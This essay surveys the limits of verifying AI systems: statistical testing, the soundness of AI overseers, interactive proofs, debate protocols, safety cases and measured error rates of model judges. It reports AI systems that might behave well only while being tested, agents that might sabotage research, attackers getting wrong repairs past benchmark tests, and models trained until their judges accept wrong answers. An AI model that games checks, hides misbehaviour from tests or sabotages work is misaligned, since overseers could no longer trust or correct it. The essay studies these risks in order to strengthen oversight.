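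A single test can refute such an assumption if it is run under the right conditions. With the larger wheels, the sensor is wrong by about 0.08 m/s at a speed of 0.5 m/s, which is within the permitted error, but by 0.17 m/s at 1 m/s, which exceeds it. An engineer who tests the robot only below 0.6 m/s will therefore never see the violation.

Passed tests support an assumption only while the conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues say that after a million miles without an intervention, a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of a clean record. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record supports only a rate below about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the figure may no longer hold if human drivers start to behave more aggressively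 around such cars.

Testing can also check a specification, which no proof can do by itself. Anthropic and Theorem's project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To check that this interpreter behaves like the standard one, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. According to OpenNET, the results matched in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 differences, all known edge cases.

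Gumbau Mezquita proves that if a tester examines only a finite set of inputs that can be worked out in advance, some program will pass every test and misbehave on other inputs. Random tests are harder for such a program to pass, though they can still miss a rare failure. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that an AI system, unlike a wheel, might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Tests are therefore better evidence about sensors and floors than about the AI itself, which is a good reason to put a simple, proven controller between the AI and the motors.

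Even for sensors and floors, strong guarantees require a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, with an ε of one in a million, this lower bound falls to 37% in about 28 hours. To support a 99% guarantee for one year by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the owners would need about 300 robot-years without a single violation of the model, in conditions like those the robot will meet.

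## Do AI overseers of other models have anything like soundness?

Nobody can write a formal specification for much of what AI systems do, such as drafting a contract or planning research, so people rely on an overseer to judge the work. The overseer may be a trained model or a person helped by one. It has no axioms or rules of inference, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to it directly, as *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out. Löb's theorem does not apply directly either, because an overseer can accept both A and "if A, then B" and still reject B.

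For the same reason, a contradiction does less damage in an overseer than in a theory. A model that approves a plan in one wording and rejects it in another may still judge most other plans correctly. Consistency is also less useful in an overseer, because one that says a program never fails may not have checked the request on which it fails.

An AI overseer comes closest to soundness when it has a low false acceptance rate on the cases it will review, and closest to consistency when its verdicts agree with each other.

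### What a low error rate guarantees

Suppose 10% of the plans proposed for the warehouse robot are bad, and the overseer accepts 1% of bad plans and 95% of good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it accepts 855 of the 900 good ones and one of the 100 bad ones, so about 0.1% of the accepted plans are bad.

That figure depends on the planner as much as on the overseer. If only one plan in 1,000 is good, the same overseer accepts about ten bad plans for every good one. Asking the planner to keep trying until a plan passes doesn't change this ratio. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that a weak model with an imperfect verifier can't match a strong enough model, however many attempts it makes. In their programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized. Later attempts are mostly at problems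 the model can't solve, where a pass is more likely to be a mistake.

Now suppose an optimiser submits 1,000 bad plans, each with an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that the overseer rejects them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. After 69 attempts, it is already more likely than not that at least one bad plan has passed. To keep the chance of this happening over 1,000 attempts to 1%, the overseer would need a false acceptance rate of about one in 100,000.

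Real attempts are not independent. Small variations on a rejected plan may all fail for the same reason, but an optimiser can also learn from each rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses software tests to decide whether a program repair is correct. An attacker with one attempt got a wrong repair past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and an attacker that could revise its attempts did so on 28.5%.

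The same problem arises when a company trains a model by rewarding whatever the overseer accepts. If the overseer's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they mostly weaken the learning signal. Gupta and Joshi give the scaling factor as 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, which is 0.94 for the overseer above. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors, though another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another experiment, the overseer had a planted flaw that the model could learn to trigger, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the flaw. So an error rate measured before training is weak evidence about safety during training unless one also knows whether the model can learn to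 cause the errors.

### Soundness against every prover

Interactive proofs avoid this problem because their error bound holds against every prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to take part in such proofs. The model gives an answer, and a fixed verification program queries the model and then accepts or rejects the answer. For any question and any wrong answer, the program must accept with probability at most s, even if the model has the program's code and unlimited computing power.

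Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, the model also supplies 3 and −2. The program checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger. No such proof exists for a wrong answer, so s is 0 here and repeated attempts don't help.

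A small, 6.3-million-parameter model learned to give the right answer 98.6% of the time and to prove it 96% of the time. The program that checks the proofs rejects a few correct answers but accepts no wrong ones. If a program instead accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a model that passes with probability β is correct with probability at least β − s. If s is one in a million, 1,000 attempts to get a wrong answer accepted have at most about a 0.1% chance of success.

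This assumes that someone has written the verification program and proved that its soundness error s is small. That requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for common divisors but not for whether a plan is harmless. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task.

Prover–verifier games use a trained model as the verifier, whereas self-proving models use a hand-written program, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out. A prover writes a solution, and the verifier estimates the probability that it is correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a prover checkable if some verifier always accepts its correct answers and no adversarial proof can make that verifier accept a wrong one. In that paper's version of the game, one model solves the problem and another turns the solution into a checkable proof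 without changing the answer.

The condition on adversarial proofs is as strong as the one for self-proving models, but nobody can prove that it holds for AI overseers. Training the verifier against a model that tries to fool it covers only the deceptions that model finds. More training doesn't necessarily reduce the verifier's errors either. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that a model reasons better when it checks its own work, if the checking errors stay within certain bounds. But reinforcement learning made their models check themselves more often without reliably reducing those errors.

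### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using a second model to find the first one's errors. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous. Suppose the owners want to know how many of about a million robot trips broke a safety rule. One model, Alice, says 12, and must then say how many of the 12 were in each half of the trips. If her total is wrong, so is her count for at least one half, and her opponent Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 halvings a single trip is left, which a person checks by watching the recording. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers, with a judge who only has to add,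 subtract and test whether one number is prime. They prove that, with perfect play and a judge that is an efficient algorithm, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponentially long.

The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested for each setting. The proposal also depends on the judge being right wherever the debate ends, which a low average error rate doesn't ensure. If a person would misread 1% of the recordings, Alice can choose one of those roughly 10,000 trips to lie about. Bob correctly traces the error to that trip, but the person misreads the recording and rules against him.

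Bob also has to know which half is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says none of the ranges contains a factor. Both models can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors, so Bob can't tell which range to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also appeared in experiments with human debaters.

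*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice still breaks the question into subclaims, but Bob only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She gains points if later rounds show she was right about the direction, and more points if Bob's error was larger. In the last round, human judgement settles the matter.

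If Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither model can tell which it is, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely choose a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. So she gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

The guarantee has two parts. Let S be a certain positive score.

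- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer all the subquestions correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a score of at least S on most questions, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power keeps her average score to at most S times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

So if training finds such a Bob and Alice still averages close to S, nearly all her answers are correct. The soundness part doesn't need her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that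 must all be correct, ρ is 100. Alice can score almost nothing with such an argument even if it is valid, because S shrinks quickly as ρ grows.

This is weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, since it limits the average error over many questions without limiting the error on any particular one. Bob's extra computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

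Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They use a single prover instead, but require that the result stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change. Random checks can then be enough to catch false answers that would change the result. If the prover must answer at least 5% of the questions falsely to change it, 100 random checks have at least a 99.4% chance of finding a false answer. If one false answer in a million is enough, the same checks have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, and no efficient protocol of this kind can cover every such case. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes the single-prover approach more efficient by letting the verifier return the prover to an earlier state, which is possible if the verifier controls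 the machine on which the prover runs.

Brown-Cohen et al. and Chen et al. both treat human judgement as the definition of a correct answer, so their protocols can work perfectly and still reproduce a mistake that people consistently make, much as a bug-free proof kernel accepts whatever follows from a false axiom.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on such a protocol. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an offline data centre, and the company trains it through debate, both before and during its use. The argument makes four claims:

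1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays it well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. That many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim has two parts, which resemble the two claims about a proof checker. Buhl and colleagues imagine a complete debate, too large to run in practice, that explores every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each line. The developer must show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers as the complete one, and that the complete one mostly gives true answers. A theorem like the one for prover-estimator debate supports only the first part.

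The second part depends on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones do not, so the case needs a limit on how often people, and the models that imitate them, make the same mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect this limit to be one of the hardest parts to establish. They suggest comparing judges with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but note that the results may not carry over to other subjects. They also describe a false argument that could survive even if every judgement is right. It uses a term with different meanings in different subclaims, and each judge sees only one subclaim.

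Before anyone uses the agent's final research paper, a separately trained version of the model debates it several times, and the paper must pass every debate. This helps against random mistakes, but an argument that exploits a bias that humans share may pass every time.

The error rate matters for the fourth claim. If the agent takes 50,000 actions between rounds of retraining and 0.1% of them are bad, there are 50 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chose them to do as much harm together as possible. The developer then has to show that 50 such actions can't cause a disaster, which is plausible in an offline data centre but not for a system that could do great harm with one action. They say that current techniques do not support a strong safety argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its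 development, while established safety engineering uses them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### When a person carries out the checks

People make mistakes even when a protocol tells them exactly what to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for these mistakes in its guarantee. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. The false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person multiplies these bounds as it passes each check, and accepts the claim once the product is small enough. This limits the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model outputs.

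Their example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. The organiser checks one requirement at random each time. If a single requirement fails, q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, the bound for each passed check is 0.991, and the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. A careless mistake in any of those checks could also lead the organiser to reject a good schedule.

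Better checks help far more than extra ones. In another example, a person verifies a matrix product with five random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. With assumed values for human reliability, the risk of false acceptance is at most 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact check, but a person is more likely to make a mistake doing it, and the upper bound on the risk is 6.2%.

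In these examples, q comes from the structure of the task, but c has to come from evidence about people and has to hold for whatever the model says, including answers designed to confuse.

### Contradictions expose errors, but agreement does not establish truth

When nobody can judge a model's answers directly, researchers can still look for contradictions among them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his record.

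If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so contradictions give a minimum error rate even when nobody knows which answer is wrong. If the answers contradict each other in 6% of separate pairs, at least 3% of all the answers are wrong. Contradictions give no maximum, because a model that makes the same mistake however the question is worded never contradicts itself.

Such checks are stronger if people can establish one side of the comparison themselves. If an overseer reports that the warehouse program answers every request within a second, the program's owners can time request 7. A slow answer exposes the mistake even if the overseer's own statements all agree. Consistency protects a theory's Π1 theorems from error in the same way, but the theory includes all such calculations, while an overseer is tested only against the ones that people try.

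Wen and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), used coherence to train models without human labels. Their algorithm scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each label from the others and by how few contradictions the set contains. For instance, two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be correct if they give different answers. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, adds and changes others, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the resulting labels. On tests of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers.

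This is good evidence that pretrained models already represent these concepts and that coherence can bring them out, but it doesn't show that coherent labels are true. The method did no better than chance on an arbitrary standard, a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model singled out that standard. It finds whichever coherent labelling is most natural to the model. If that labelling marks what people find convincing instead of what is true, the labels can be just as coherent.

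Agreement between different models has the same limit. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, decided whether AI agents had cheated on machine learning tasks. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases, and the human label differed from the judges' on 5 of the 23 where the judges agreed. This shows that the judges can agree and both be wrong, though it doesn't estimate their overall accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine leading model judges overlap so much that together they are worth about two independent votes.

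### How often model judges accept wrong work

Measured error rates vary widely with the judge and the task. Some of the figures below come from two difficult question sets: GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many expert subjects. For these figures, one model questioned another about its answer, and an answer counts as accepted only if it passed unchanged.

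| Verifier and task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers not accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 questioning Sonnet 4.6, GPQA Diamond | 14.9% | 33.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
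| The same pair, Humanity's Last Exam | 32.1% | 75.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 26.5% | Zhang and colleagues |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Of the 158 answers it accepted, 134 were wrong. The same verifier had done fairly well on GPQA, so a rate measured on questions a judge can handle doesn't carry over to harder ones.

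Judges can do much better on suitable tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 judged whether models had cheated on programming problems. On the unambiguous problems, it made one false accusation and missed no known cheating. *EvilGenie* warns that these are short contest problems and other researchers have had less success with larger programs.

Training a model against a judge can make the judge accept more wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training rewarded the answers it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When it could reason at length, it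 got most answers right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was under 9 percentage points.

A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, even when all three had to agree. Shared errors explain only part of this. Individually, the judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so the panel would have accepted 47% even if their errors had been independent. The training had produced wrong answers that each judge often accepted, although only one of the three was used in it.

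Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't always make it reliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model against a small judge that could see the correct answer to every problem. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's accuracy on the test questions peaked early. Two methods that restrain how training changes the model largely prevented this.

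Zhou found a more direct remedy, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, while a judge that was only told to work out the problem and compare the results still accepted 72%. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. Using this judge for the reward also kept false acceptances at zero during training. But the limit rises with the judge's error rate, to 50% for a judge that gets half the problems wrong, and people most need an overseer's help with work that the overseer could not do itself.
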